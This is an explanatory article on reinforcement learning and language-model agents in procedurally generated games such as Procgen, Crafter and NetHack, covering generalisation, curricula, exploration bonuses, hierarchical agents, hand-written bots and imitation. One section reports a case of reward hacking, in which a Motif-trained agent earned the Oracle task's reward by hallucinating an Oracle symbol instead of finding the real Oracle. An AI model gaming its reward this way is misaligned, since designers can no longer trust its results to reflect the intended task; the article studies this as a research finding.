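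Crafter and NLE, as researchers normally use them, do not measure the generalisation gap, because the agent trains on a new world in every episode. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weak test of generalisation, because it checks for little beyond memorisation. They still want it to become standard in reinforcement learning, because researchers used to test agents in the exact environment where they had trained them.

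### How many training worlds an agent needs

To measure the generalisation gap, researchers have to limit the number of training worlds. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Procgen's 16 games, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built training sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels for each game. They trained a PPO agent on each set for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels from the full range. An agent trained on 100 levels spends about 2 million steps on each one, which is plenty of time to memorise it, compared with about 2,000 steps per level when there are 100,000.

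OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) reports that agents memorised small training sets in almost every game. They needed 500 to 1,000 levels before they began to generalise, and in some games as many as 10,000 to close the gap between training and test performance. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved performance on the training levels, which is unusual in machine learning because larger training sets are normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set includes some easy levels, and that what the agent learns on those helps it with the harder ones.

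In a second experiment, the researchers imitated the way agents train on Atari games. Every episode began on the same first level, the levels followed in a fixed order, and any failure ended the episode. The agents improved steadily during training and became competent at the first several levels of most games, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, almost nothing the agents had learned worked on other levels.

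Küttler and colleagues ran a similar test on NetHack. They trained agents on restricted sets of seeds, either to maximise the game's score or to find the staircase, and tested them on 100 held-back seeds. Performance on the held-back seeds rose steadily with the number of training seeds. Agents trained on few seeds did very well in training and poorly in the test, but the gap was narrow with about 1,000 seeds or more. Küttler and colleagues concluded that this much variety makes memorisation infeasible.

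The result for 1,000 dungeons applies only to simple play on the first few levels, because the agents of 2020 rarely got far and used only a few kinds of action. An agent with a richer strategy has more to learn and probably needs more than 1,000 dungeons. An agent can also play badly and still have a narrow gap between its scores on old and new seeds, as these agents did.

### New maps under the same rules

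The training and test worlds in these experiments come from the same generator, so the agent meets new arrangements of rooms, monsters and items under the same rules. In every Crafter world, for example, lava kills and a pickaxe requires the same materials. In Kirk and colleagues' catalogue of 55 environments, Crafter, NLE and MiniHack vary only the state of the world from episode to episode. Procgen also varies the graphics, but none of the four varies the game's rules or its goal.

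A trained agent could face at least four kinds of novelty, and the benchmarks cover them unevenly.

| What is new in the test | Procgen | Crafter and Craftax | NLE | MiniHack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Character | No | No | If researchers leave some roles out of training | If researchers change the character |
| Mechanics | No | Hardly: Craftax shuffles the effects of its potions | By chance, when a rare monster or item appears | If researchers leave some things out of the training levels |
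| Game | Only in a 2020 competition | No | No | Partly: it includes puzzles copied from other benchmarks |

The NLE criterion requires agents to play random characters, but an agent trained on all 13 roles has already played each of them, so this doesn't quite test generalisation to new characters. A researcher could test that by training an agent on 12 roles and having it play the 13th. Küttler and colleagues proposed studying transfer to unseen characters, but in their main experiments they trained a separate agent for each of four characters.

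NetHack is so large that an agent meets unfamiliar things even without a special test, since many monsters appear rarely. Some resemble monsters the agent already knows, as a wolf resembles a coyote, so experience with one should help with the other. Küttler and colleagues describe chameleons as a particular problem because they keep turning into other creatures, including ones the agent has hardly ever seen. These encounters test whether an agent can cope with novelty, but they happen at random, so researchers cannot easily tell how much they contributed to a result.

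Kirk and colleagues criticise all worlds that depend only on a seed because the researcher can choose how many worlds to train on but not what differs between them. They recommend environments that combine random generation with direct control over these differences, such as MiniHack. A researcher could then train an agent in some rooms with lava and others with monsters, and test it in rooms that contain both. This is harder than a test with new layouts, and harder still if the test includes something absent from training. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to succeed in that last case, because nothing in training shows the agent what to do. They expect success to require prior knowledge, built-in assumptions or learning during the test.

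*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes the 2020 Procgen competition, which added four hidden games to the 16 public ones. The organisers evaluated the entries end to end, including the training, so the hidden games tested whether a training method worked on a new game rather than whether an agent that had mastered one game could play another.

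### Choosing the training worlds

A generator produces many worlds that are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) points out that an agent wastes training steps if it gets a difficult level too early. Its method, PLR, is one of the automatic curricula that Craftax's designers later tested. Researchers call the program that picks the worlds the "teacher".

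Many teachers choose worlds by regret, which is the best possible return in a world minus the return the agent gets. Regret is zero both in worlds the agent has mastered and in impossible worlds, where even a perfect agent would earn nothing. High regret therefore indicates a world that the agent could solve but doesn't yet. The best possible return is usually unknown, so the teacher has to estimate regret. PLR does this by measuring how far the agent's results exceed its own predictions. An older method, PAIRED, trains two agents and uses the difference between their returns, while a third network learns to build worlds that make this difference large.

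Samvelyan and colleagues tried PAIRED in MiniHack, with a teacher that built 5-by-5 rooms by placing walls, lava, monsters and locked doors. The agent trained only in these rooms, but it improved on a larger two-room test with the same hazards.

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) got a larger effect with ACCEL, which they introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*. ACCEL starts from empty rooms, adds or removes a few obstacles at a time, and keeps the edited versions that have high regret, so the worlds become harder as the agent improves. The researchers trained agents for about 350 million steps in mazes of 15 by 15 cells, then tested them in new mazes of 51 by 51. The ACCEL agents solved 53% of these and the PLR agents 25%, while agents from all the other methods failed, including those that had trained on random mazes. The successful agents roughly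 followed the left-hand rule, which means keeping a hand on the left wall until the exit appears. This rule works in mazes of that type of any size, so the agents did not need to have seen a similar layout.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested ACCEL on a 7-by-7 MiniHack grid where touching lava ends the episode. With ten lava tiles, ACCEL averaged 0.49 out of 1, and no other method exceeded 0.35. On a human-designed lava crossing, no method exceeded 0.05. The agents had improved at the kind of grid the generator makes, but this hardly helped them with a different kind.

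Later studies found smaller advantages. *TRACED* (2025) tested its own method and ACCEL on large mazes of the same type. ACCEL solved 20% and the new method 27%, but results varied by more than 20 percentage points between training runs, so the difference means little. *PACE* (2026) used a 16-room maze that Parker-Holder and colleagues had also used. In the earlier paper, PLR agents solved it in 95% of attempts and agents trained on random mazes in 87%. In *PACE*, agents trained with the same version of PLR solved it in 52% of attempts and those trained on random mazes in 79%. ACCEL beat both in each paper, but the evidence that a curriculum reliably beats training on random worlds is weaker than the first results suggested.

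One possible reason is that the estimates of regret are poor. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead ranks worlds by learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in that world. Learnability is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and zero when it always fails or always succeeds. The paper cites 2024 work by Rutherford and colleagues, which found that two common estimates of regret correlate poorly with learnability and that ranking worlds by learnability often worked better. The formula applies only to tasks that end in success or failure, so it does not directly fit a game with many partial rewards.

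### Language models and prior knowledge

Even in a newly generated NetHack dungeon, a language model can use a lot of existing information about the game. The source code is public, the game comes with a guidebook, and players have written a large wiki and many "spoilers", documents that reveal the game's secrets. A model may have been trained on all of this, and some agents can look things up while they play.

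Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes material from the test, and it usually means the model has memorised the answers. A new seed prevents such memorisation because it generates a map that no existing guide describes. Küttler and colleagues note that advice on NetHack is necessarily general. For example, it explains how a monster behaves but does not list the steps to victory. A model trained on such advice still has an advantage because it knows the rules, which are the same in every dungeon.

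This protection depends on keeping the test seeds secret. If researchers reused a fixed public set, recordings of those games could end up in later models' training data. An agent that had the seed and could run the source code might also generate parts of the dungeon in advance.

In 2021, Hafner objected to the amount of item knowledge that NetHack requires, and described Crafter as "focusing more on generalization than memorization of facts". For an agent trained from scratch, the problem is mainly the extra practice needed to learn these facts. A language model may already know them, so a good result may partly reflect what it has read.

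Prior knowledge also helps a language model in Crafter, because its training data includes text about Minecraft. Crafter has far fewer facts to learn than NetHack, so a model can learn most of them before it plays. The contrast between the two games is therefore much weaker for language models than for the agents Hafner had in mind.

Küttler and colleagues hoped that agents would learn to use NetHack's written guides, as people do, and thought this could improve generalisation and reduce the practice an agent needs. In the same paper, however, they wrote that the wider benefit would come from solving NetHack's problems with "minimal environment-specific heuristics", meaning few tricks that work only in that game. An agent that wins with the help of a wiki has shown that it can apply written knowledge, a valuable skill in any field that has manuals, but not that it could have worked out the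 rules without the wiki.

Knowing the rules is not enough to play well. GPT-5 had very likely read about NetHack in training, but it rarely reached level 4 when it chose every key press itself. An agent also has to recognise which general advice applies to its current situation, and a generated dungeon tests this well because the situations are new. GPT-6 Astra's open-book win in September 2026 is evidence of this ability, but much weaker evidence that a model can discover how an unfamiliar world works.

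Researchers could test discovery separately by changing the rules as well as the map. In an altered NetHack, mirrors might no longer work on Medusa, and grease might attract krakens instead of stopping them. An agent that trusted the wiki would keep making the same mistakes unless it learned from what happened in the game. If the same agent also played the ordinary game, the drop in its performance on the altered version would show how much it had relied on knowing the rules.

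## Exploration and delayed reward in very long games

An agent that trains from scratch learns only from rewards. In a very long game, it may never find a reward, and if it does, it may not learn which of its earlier actions led to it. A language model, by contrast, can begin a game of NetHack with knowledge from its training text.

### Finding a reward by chance

If an untrained agent picks at random from k actions and a reward requires n particular actions in a row, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/kⁿ. Throwing a dagger at a monster in NetHack takes three keys: the command, the dagger's letter and a direction. With NLE's 93 actions, a random agent gets all three right about once in 800,000 attempts. Two such throws in a row take six keys, which come up about once in 650 billion attempts. Matthews and colleagues trained agents for 40 billion steps, which is only a sixteenth of that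 number.

Cutting the number of actions from 93 to 20 makes any given three-key sequence about a hundred times more likely, but it prevents the agent from doing anything that needs the other keys. Real games are easier to explore than this calculation suggests, because many routes lead to the same staircase. But the agent also has to stay alive, and if each step carries a 1% risk of death, only about 0.7% of attempts last 500 steps.

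The NetHack agents that Küttler and colleagues described in 2020 went much deeper into the dungeon when they earned points along the way. Monks trained with those points reached level 5.4 on average. In the Oracle task, where the only positive reward came from reaching the Oracle on levels 5 to 9, monks with the same network and the same amount of training averaged level 1.1. They hardly ever left the first level because they had received no reward for doing so.

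### Learning from a late reward

A reward n steps in the future is weighted by γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. The table shows how quickly γⁿ shrinks as n grows.

| Discount factor γ | Value 100 steps ahead | 1,000 steps ahead | 10,000 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.000045 |
| 0.9995 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

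With a discount factor of γ, a reward 1/(1 − γ) steps away keeps about 37% of its value, so raising γ from 0.999 to 0.9999 extends the agent's horizon from 1,000 to 10,000 steps.

Raising the discount factor γ makes learning noisier, because the estimated value of an action then depends on thousands of later events, most of them unrelated to it. Suppose picking up a can of grease adds one point to the final total on average, while luck makes the totals vary by about 100 points from game to game. An average over n games is uncertain by about 100/√n points, so it takes about 10,000 games to reduce the uncertainty to one point, the size of the effect.

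In NetHack runs of 8 billion steps, Matthews and colleagues found that PPO's return rose as they increased the discount factor γ to 0.9995 and collapsed at higher values. They think noisier estimates caused the collapse. Even at 0.9995, a reward 10,000 steps away is discounted to less than 1% of its value, so researchers have tried several ways of supplying earlier rewards.

### Random network distillation

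One way is to reward novelty. In a game with few states, researchers can count visits and give a bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit to a state, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This fails when almost no state occurs twice. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the count with a neural network's prediction error. Their method, RND, works as follows:

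1. The researchers create a target network with random weights and never train it. It turns each observation into a list of numbers that have no meaning but are always the same for the same observation.
2. A second network, the predictor, receives the same observation and tries to produce the same numbers.
3. The agent's bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², where x is the observation, f is the target and f̂ is the predictor. The researchers rescale it so that its typical size stays steady during training.
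4. The predictor then trains on what the agent has seen, so its error, and with it the bonus, shrinks for similar observations.

Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros mixed with one other digit. As that digit's share of the mixture grew, the predictor's error on new images of it fell.

A simpler bonus would reward errors in predicting the next observation, but random events stay unpredictable, so an agent might spend the whole game watching television static or tossing a coin. The target network's output is deterministic, so the predictor can in principle learn it completely.

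Burda and colleagues also let the novelty reward carry over from one game to the next. If it ended at death, the agent would undervalue a risky jump towards an unexplored room, since it can go on exploring in its next game. The game's own reward stops at death, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this endlessly. The agent estimates the two kinds of future reward separately, so each can have its own discount factor.

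In Montezuma's Revenge, the best RND agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms and occasionally completed the level. An agent that received only the novelty bonus still found more than half of the rooms.

The results in NetHack were mixed. The table shows how adding RND changed the averages for Küttler and colleagues' agents.

| Task and measure | Monk | Valkyrie | Wizard | Tourist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
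| Staircase: success rate, percentage points | +13.6 | +16.3 | −13.0 | +6.5 |
| Score: points | +32 | +74 | +38 | +208 |
| Score: dungeon level | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Gold: dungeon level | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Eating: steps survived | −152 | −292 | −373 | −19 |

The exploration bonus improved most of the staircase results and all four scores, but in the score task only the tourist got much deeper into the dungeon. The bonus made every hero's results worse in the eating task. One likely reason is that agents do well in that task by repeatedly hunting for food, which soon stops being new, while the bonus draws them towards unfamiliar places.

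RND did not help with the Oracle task. Agents that Küttler and colleagues trained on the novelty bonus alone made no significant progress through the dungeon, even when every game used the same seed.

### When almost every state is new

In Montezuma's Revenge, a large prediction error usually means that the agent has found a room it hardly knows, but in NetHack even the first room is different in every game. If the predictor's error is high for every new layout, the agent earns about the same bonus everywhere, which doesn't help it decide where to go. If the predictor learns what dungeons look like in general, the bonus fades. Küttler and colleagues often saw the bonus collapse early in training, and reduced the predictor's training signal to a hundredth to slow this. They concluded that rewarding novelty or surprise was probably not enough for NetHack, because an agent constantly meets new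 states and unexpected events there.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that RND's bonus is not a count of visits, and that how quickly it fades depends on the details of how the predictor trains. Researchers therefore can't choose in advance how many visits make a place familiar.

Episodic bonuses handle changing worlds by resetting at the start of each game. A room counts as new if the hero has not yet been there in the current game, even if the agent saw many similar rooms in earlier games. The simplest version counts how often each state has occurred since the game began, but this needs a suitable definition of a state. NetHack's clock advances every turn, so if the clock is part of the state, nearly every state occurs only once. NLE's scout reward is in effect an episodic bonus, and it avoids this problem because people chose to count only map cells.

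E3B, the method in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), learns what to compare. It trains a network to look at two successive observations and work out which action the agent took between them. To do this, the network has to represent things the agent can affect, such as the hero's position, and can ignore most of the rest. This gives a list of features φ for each observation, and the bonus is

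b = φᵀC⁻¹φ,

where the matrix C summarises the features of all earlier observations in the same game. The formula amounts to drawing an ellipse around those features and giving a larger bonus to an observation that lies further out.

For example, suppose there are two features and C starts as the identity matrix. After nine steps with φ = (1, 0), C has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. One more step of the same kind earns 1/10, while a first step with φ = (0, 1) earns 1. The agent therefore gains more by doing something different, even if both kinds of step were common in earlier games.

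*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) combined E3B with bonuses based on all of training, including RND, in MiniHack, either by adding or by multiplying them. With multiplication, the agent earns a large bonus only for something new in the current game and rare across training. Another of the bonuses, NovelD, compares RND's error before and after each step and rewards the agent only when it moves from a familiar place to a less familiar one.

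These refinements have not made much difference in the full game. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) found that neither E3B nor NovelD did better than RND on NetHack tasks with sparse rewards. In Craftax, E3B reduced the return. All of these bonuses also don't depend on whether a discovery is useful, so an agent can receive as much for finding an unusual dead end as for finding a weapon it will need later.

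### Motif: a reward from a language model's preferences

Motif uses a language model to judge which events are good for the player. The model receives only the game's short text messages, not the map, and it does not choose actions. These messages appear on 10 to 20% of NetHack's screens, for example when the hero kills a monster or begins to starve.

Klissarov and colleagues first collected messages from games played by agents learning to maximise the score, so they needed no human games. They recorded 100 games after every 100 million steps in each of ten training runs. They then showed pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and prompted it to summarise what it knew about NetHack, explain the two messages and say which it preferred, if either.

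Next, they trained a reward model, a smaller network that gives each message a number r. The model's probability that message a beats message b is

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Training adjusts the values until these probabilities fit Llama 2's choices. For example, if one message's value is 2 higher than another's, the model gives the first message an 88% chance of being preferred. When Llama 2 has no preference, training pushes the two values closer together.

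Finally, a PPO agent was trained to play NetHack, with the reward model's score for each message used either alone or added to the game's reward. Low scores counted as zero because they were mostly noise. The reward for a message also shrank each time it reappeared in the same game, which kept the agent from repeating one rewarding event forever. Llama 2 was used only before this stage, so it did not slow down the training.

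Agents trained only on Motif's reward scored higher than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. The agents trained on score alone hurried down the dungeon, where each new level gave them points but also brought more dangerous monsters. The agents trained on Motif's reward alone killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and lived longer. Klissarov and colleagues also found that Motif often rewarded an event before its benefits arrived, which makes credit assignment easier.

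Motif also helped with sparser tasks. When the game gave a reward only for reaching level 3 or level 4, agents with RND or without any bonus never succeeded, while agents with Motif made significant progress. On the easier task of reaching level 2, Motif's agents learned faster, but RND's ended up with a higher success rate. In the Oracle task, agents with both Motif's reward and the game's reward succeeded about 30% of the time. Klissarov and colleagues knew of no earlier method that had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations.

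### Finding the Oracle by hallucinating

The agent with the 30% success rate earned its reward by hallucinating an Oracle symbol next to its hero, so the rate does not measure how often it met the real Oracle. *AI Finds A Way* reports that the agent sought out a drug to cause the hallucination.

A rough calculation shows why this could be so much easier than finding the real Oracle. Suppose hallucination makes each monster look like one of 400 creatures, chosen at random every turn. A hallucinating hero who spends 400 turns near a monster then has a 63% chance of seeing it look like the Oracle at least once. The hero doesn't need to survive the deeper levels or search them for the right room.

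Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". Each reward seemed reasonable by itself, but an agent that maximised both did something the task's designers did not want. Agents with only the task's reward almost never received it, so they were unlikely to discover the trick. Motif's reward gave the agent a reason to explore, and once hallucinating had led to the task's reward, that reward probably reinforced it. Better exploration can therefore make a flaw in a reward more harmful. NLE could close this loophole by ignoring Oracle symbols while the hero is hallucinating, but that would not protect against loopholes nobody has noticed.

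### A controller with two aims

Another way to handle a long game is to make fewer decisions. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy called the controller picks a goal, and a low-level policy chooses the individual actions. If each goal lasts 100 steps, the controller makes only 100 decisions in a game of 10,000 steps.

This can speed up learning, but it also restricts what the agent can do. Matthews and colleagues cite a theorem that divides the agent's total loss, compared with perfect play, into two parts:

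total loss = the controller's loss while learning + T × (V* − V*_Ω).

Here T is the number of steps, V* is the best possible average reward per step, and V*_Ω is the best average that any controller could achieve with the available aims. Making fewer decisions can reduce the first part. But if the available aims rule out the best way to play and lower the best achievable average reward by 0.01 points per step, the agent loses 100 points over 10,000 steps, however well its controller learns.

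In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) used a controller that chooses between two goals in NetHack, raising the score and regaining health. The controller also chooses how long to pursue the goal, from a list of durations in which each is twice the previous one. For each goal, a lower-level policy trains only on the change in score or health, as if it would stay in control for the rest of the game. The controller's reward is the score gained while its choice is in force.

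The method, called SOL, uses one network for the controller and both lower-level policies, with an extra input that indicates which of them is active, so a GPU can process them together. SOL ran at 43,000 steps per second, compared with 50,000 for an ordinary PPO agent and at most 1,200 for the older hierarchical methods in the test. Training for 30 billion steps took about two weeks. At 1,200 steps per second it would have taken more than nine months, which is why there is no direct comparison with those methods in NetHack.

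Henaff and colleagues built two small MiniHack tasks to isolate delayed reward. In one, the hero faces more zombies than it can fight at once, but can retreat to a temple to heal. Healing fully can take more than 100 steps and earns nothing until the hero returns to the fight. SOL kept improving, while all the other agents levelled off at about five kills.

In the other task, the hero has 40 steps in a corridor with gold at one end and a staircase at the other. Each piece of gold is worth 1 point, and the staircase is worth 20 points but ends the game. An agent that only collects gold or only heads for the stairs gets 20. The best plan is to pick up eight pieces and then turn back, which scores 28. SOL came close to this score, while the other agents stayed between 20 and 23 even with longer training. Those agents had found both rewards but had not learned when to switch from one to the other,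 so exploration alone does not explain their lower scores.

In NetHack, SOL scored higher than PPO and was still improving after 30 billion steps. Its advantage came from combining a two-level hierarchy with rewards for both score and health. Adding a health reward to an ordinary agent did not help, probably because a constant reward for health discourages fighting and exploring. A hierarchical agent trained only on the score did no better than an ordinary one. Henaff and colleagues also added Motif's reward to SOL's score objective, which worked clearly better than Motif alone.

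However, SOL's gains came from decisions that helped soon afterward, such as healing before the next fight, rather than from planning thousands of steps ahead. It used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so a reward 1,000 steps away counted for about 0.00004 of its value.

### Mixing five rewards

SOL can pursue only one aim at a time. Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces (HBS), a 2026 method by Matthews and colleagues, has a controller that mixes five rewards: for seeing new map cells, going up a level, improving armour, eating and gaining experience. The controller gives each reward one of three weights, giving 243 combinations, and a single lower-level policy follows the chosen mixture for 1 to 128 steps.

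Because the controller mixes the rewards, they no longer have to be useful individually. An agent rewarded only for going up would make no progress, but adding the scout reward, which is given for new map cells, can send it back to look for a branch it missed. The controller trains on the scout reward, so it learns to use whichever mixtures uncover more of the dungeon.

HBS learned more slowly than PPO and SOL at first, but overtook both after about 5 billion steps and finished highest after 40 billion. In any given training run, SOL tended to favour either the Gnomish Mines or the main dungeon, while HBS regularly explored both. Adding more rewards generally helped HBS and made SOL worse.

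Like SOL, HBS did not depend on a long horizon. Even with the controller's γ close to 0.99, it did better than PPO with γ = 0.9995. Matthews and colleagues suggest that HBS in effect adjusts exploration bonuses automatically during the game. Tuning even fixed bonuses by hand would mean testing 81 combinations of the four extra rewards, with five runs each, and runs tended to need more than 10 billion steps. Matthews and colleagues tested PPO with each extra reward separately and with all four together, so a better combination might have reduced HBS's lead.

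All the agents in this comparison had NetHack's full set of actions, which also shortens the horizon. They learned to make the hero rest for 99 turns with three key presses. With γ = 0.999, resting for 990 turns one step at a time would reduce the value of a later reward to 37%, while ten of these commands take only 30 steps and leave it at 97%. The delay in the zombie task would largely disappear if the agent could rest this way. PPO had the same commands, so they don't explain why HBS did better, but they make it harder to compare these results with earlier work that used fewer actions.

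### How far agents get without human games

The best reinforcement learning agents trained without data from human games now often visit both the Gnomish Mines and the Oracle, and sometimes find the entrance to Sokoban. In 2020, no agent could reliably find the Oracle even when that was its only task. Matthews and colleagues know of no earlier agents that reached these places so consistently. Longer training alone was not enough, since plain PPO rarely reached the Oracle even after 40 billion steps, 40 times as many as the 2020 agents took. The reward for going back up made a clear difference, and people chose it because they knew how the dungeon branches.

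These places are still early in the game, and none of these agents has won. In Craftax, where agents receive rewards along most of the descent, the agent that Cornelisse trained from scratch got as far as level 6 of 8.

GPT-6 Astra's winning game lasted 37,140 turns, according to Kenny. HBS practiced for about a million times as many steps as that game had turns, but it had no written knowledge of NetHack.

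## Hand-written bots, imitation and learned agents in NetHack

An agent trained from scratch has to learn how NetHack works by trial and error, but people can also write their knowledge of the game directly into a program, called a symbolic bot. Symbolic bots won NetHack years before any neural network did. Another symbolic bot, AutoAscend, outscored every trained agent in a 2021 competition, and researchers then trained networks to copy it.

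### The first bots to win

BotHack was the first bot to win NetHack. The log on the project's home page, krajj7's *BotHack*, covers the ten months this took. By June 2014, the bot could reach the Oracle, but it usually died around there because it had no fighting tactics. In October it won a game in NetHack's debug mode, where it started with very powerful equipment. By late December it was reaching the Castle, the level below Medusa, fairly regularly in ordinary games.

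The bot won only after krajj7 added a technique called pudding farming. A black pudding is a monster that the hero can split in two. Players would divide one many times, then kill the copies for the items they dropped and for corpses to sacrifice to the hero's god. According to NetHackWiki's *Pudding farming*, experts could fill whole levels with puddings and collect several hundred pages of items. Küttler and colleagues note that pudding farming strengthened the bot, which made the late fights much easier.

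BotHack won NetHack on 25 January 2015, which NetHackWiki's *Bot* lists as the first ascension by a bot. That June, slightly modified versions also won with a samurai and a knight. BotHack's winning method relied on pudding farming and no longer works, because NetHack 3.6.0 removed nearly all the benefits of that technique.

SWAGGINZZZ won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers. pellsson, in *SWAGGINZZZ*, explains how the bot did this:

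1. The public server started each game from one of about 4.3 billion seeds. A tourist begins with random amounts of gold, darts and food, which are enough to identify the seed. The bot's creators calculated the starting items for every seed and stored them in a database of about 100 gigabytes.
2. A person played the first six minutes and moved the hero to a fountain beside a wall. Fountains occasionally grant wishes. Walking into a wall uses up a random number without using a turn, so the bot could skip numbers it did not want.
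3. On its own computers, the bot ran copies of the game and attempted one stage at a time, such as getting a wish. If a copy failed, the bot skipped one random number and tried again. When a copy succeeded, the bot repeated the same moves in the real game.

The hero received 90 wishes and won in 2,087 turns, which took 7 minutes and 15 seconds. The server has since switched to unpredictable seeds and now changes them during play, according to NetHackWiki's *Random number generator*.

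Some research papers overlook these bots. For example, *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* states that winning "has never been achieved by a non-human agent". *LuckyMera* (2023), which introduces a toolkit for building NetHack bots, does credit BotHack with the first win and notes that it relied on an exploit. Counting the wins with the samurai and the knight, bots had won at least four times before 2020, while Ryan and colleagues count only two.

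Hand-written programs did well at roguelikes even before NetHack existed. In the early 1980s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote Rog-O-Matic, a program that plays Rogue. *Leaderboard*, an experimental comparison from May 2026, describes it as slightly better than human experts. In that comparison, Rog-O-Matic and five small language models each played the same dungeon five times, with ten minutes per game. Rog-O-Matic's best score was 923, and the best score by a language model was 23. Much of this gap is due to speed, since Rog-O-Matic pressed at least 2,127 keys in every game and no model pressed more than 571. Several models also got stuck in one place.

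### The NetHack Challenge

The 2021 NetHack Challenge compared hand-written and trained agents under the same rules. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that it drew 631 submissions. Agents played the full game with random characters, and could use the whole keyboard and all of NLE's observations. The organisers ranked them by number of ascensions, then median score, then mean score. Each submission played 512 games during the development phase. In the final, each team could enter three versions of its agent, and each version played 4,096 games.

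No agent came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking. Symbolic bots took the top three places. AutoAscend came first with a median of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. That is still a low score for a human player. NetHack's wiki classes scores below 2,000 as beginner scores, and winning games average 6.98 million.

The best neural entries also contained a good deal of human knowledge. RAPH, which won the neural track, used a trained network only when a monster was in view and hand-written rules for everything else. The runner-up, by a team from KakaoBrain, was trained entirely by reinforcement learning, but the team redesigned the actions and trained separate agents, with their own rewards, for five difficult roles. Third place went to Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, a small network unrelated to OpenAI's later GPT-5.

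Ranking by median score also affected how the agents played. Improving an agent's best games does not raise its median, so teams concentrated on weak characters. This gave them another reason to keep their characters near the top of the dungeon, where food eventually runs out. In 32% of AutoAscend's games, the character died after fainting from hunger.

In a later test, AutoAscend reached dungeon level 3.1 on average. In 2014, BotHack had fairly regularly reached the Castle, which is much deeper. BotHack played an older version of the game, probably with stronger characters, but its programmer was also trying to win rather than raise a median score.

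### How AutoAscend plays

AutoAscend first works out the state of the game by reading messages and menus and recording details of every level it has visited, such as the locations of altars and the age of corpses. It also identifies unknown items from clues such as their shop price.

It chooses actions using eleven main strategies, each a hand-written routine for a goal such as exploring or fighting. A controller checks each strategy's conditions at every step, and more urgent strategies interrupt less urgent ones. If a monster appears while the hero is exploring, the fighting strategy takes over, and if the hero is then badly hurt, emergency healing interrupts the fight.

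In a fight, AutoAscend scores each of 34 possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. The hero can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, write "Elbereth", or wait. The damage calculations come from NetHack's own code and the wiki.

AutoAscend follows a simple plan, according to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024). It stays on the first dungeon level until the hero reaches experience level 8, then descends quickly. Along the way it can solve Sokoban's puzzles, or dip a long sword into a fountain to obtain Excalibur, a powerful sword.

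Rules like these give AutoAscend advantages over a network that learns everything from reward. AutoAscend throws a dagger by calling a single function, whereas a random agent would almost never press the right three keys. AutoAscend also keeps useful facts in memory for thousands of turns because its programmers decided what to store.

AutoAscend's rules for food show how much trial and error a hand-written bot can avoid. The hero eats fresh, safe corpses first and stored rations when hungry. It prays when fainting from hunger, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer, because praying too often angers the gods. To learn this from reward, an agent would have to survive until it was starving and then happen to pray. It would also have to learn that a prayer failed because it had already prayed hundreds of turns earlier.

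Trained agents do sometimes discover such behaviour. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro et al., 2022) reports that some agents' scores stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. It attributes the jumps to new skills, such as praying when starving or kicking down locked doors, and describes their timing as hard to predict.

### Learning from recorded games

A network can also gain this knowledge by training on recorded games. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, the network learns to predict which key the player pressed at each step. *Dungeons and Data* introduced two large collections of NetHack games for this purpose.

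| | Human games | AutoAscend games |
|---|---|---|
| Number of games | 1,511,228 | 109,545 |
| Players | 48,454 | 1 |
| Mean score | 127,218 | 10,105 |
| Median score | 836 | 5,422 |
| Key presses included | No | Yes |

The human games come from a public server and include about 22,000 wins. AutoAscend's median score is more than six times the human median, but its mean is less than a tenth of the human mean because a few experts have very high scores. AutoAscend ranks in the top 15% of all the human players by mean score, but many of them played only a few games. It ranks in the top third of players who had scored above beginner level at least once.

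Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues trained some agents on these recordings, some with reinforcement learning, and some with both. The table shows the agents' mean scores when playing random characters.

| Training method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of AutoAscend | 554 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 868 |
| PPO plus imitation of AutoAscend | 1,282 |
| Imitation of human games | 5 |
| PPO plus imitation of human games | 884 |

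Combining imitation of AutoAscend with reinforcement learning worked best, but the agent scored only about an eighth as much as AutoAscend. Small mistakes add up in such long games. AutoAscend's median game lasts about 28,000 steps, so a network that picked a different key 1% of the time would differ from it about 280 times. Each difference can lead to a situation that AutoAscend never encountered, where the network has little in the recorded games to imitate.

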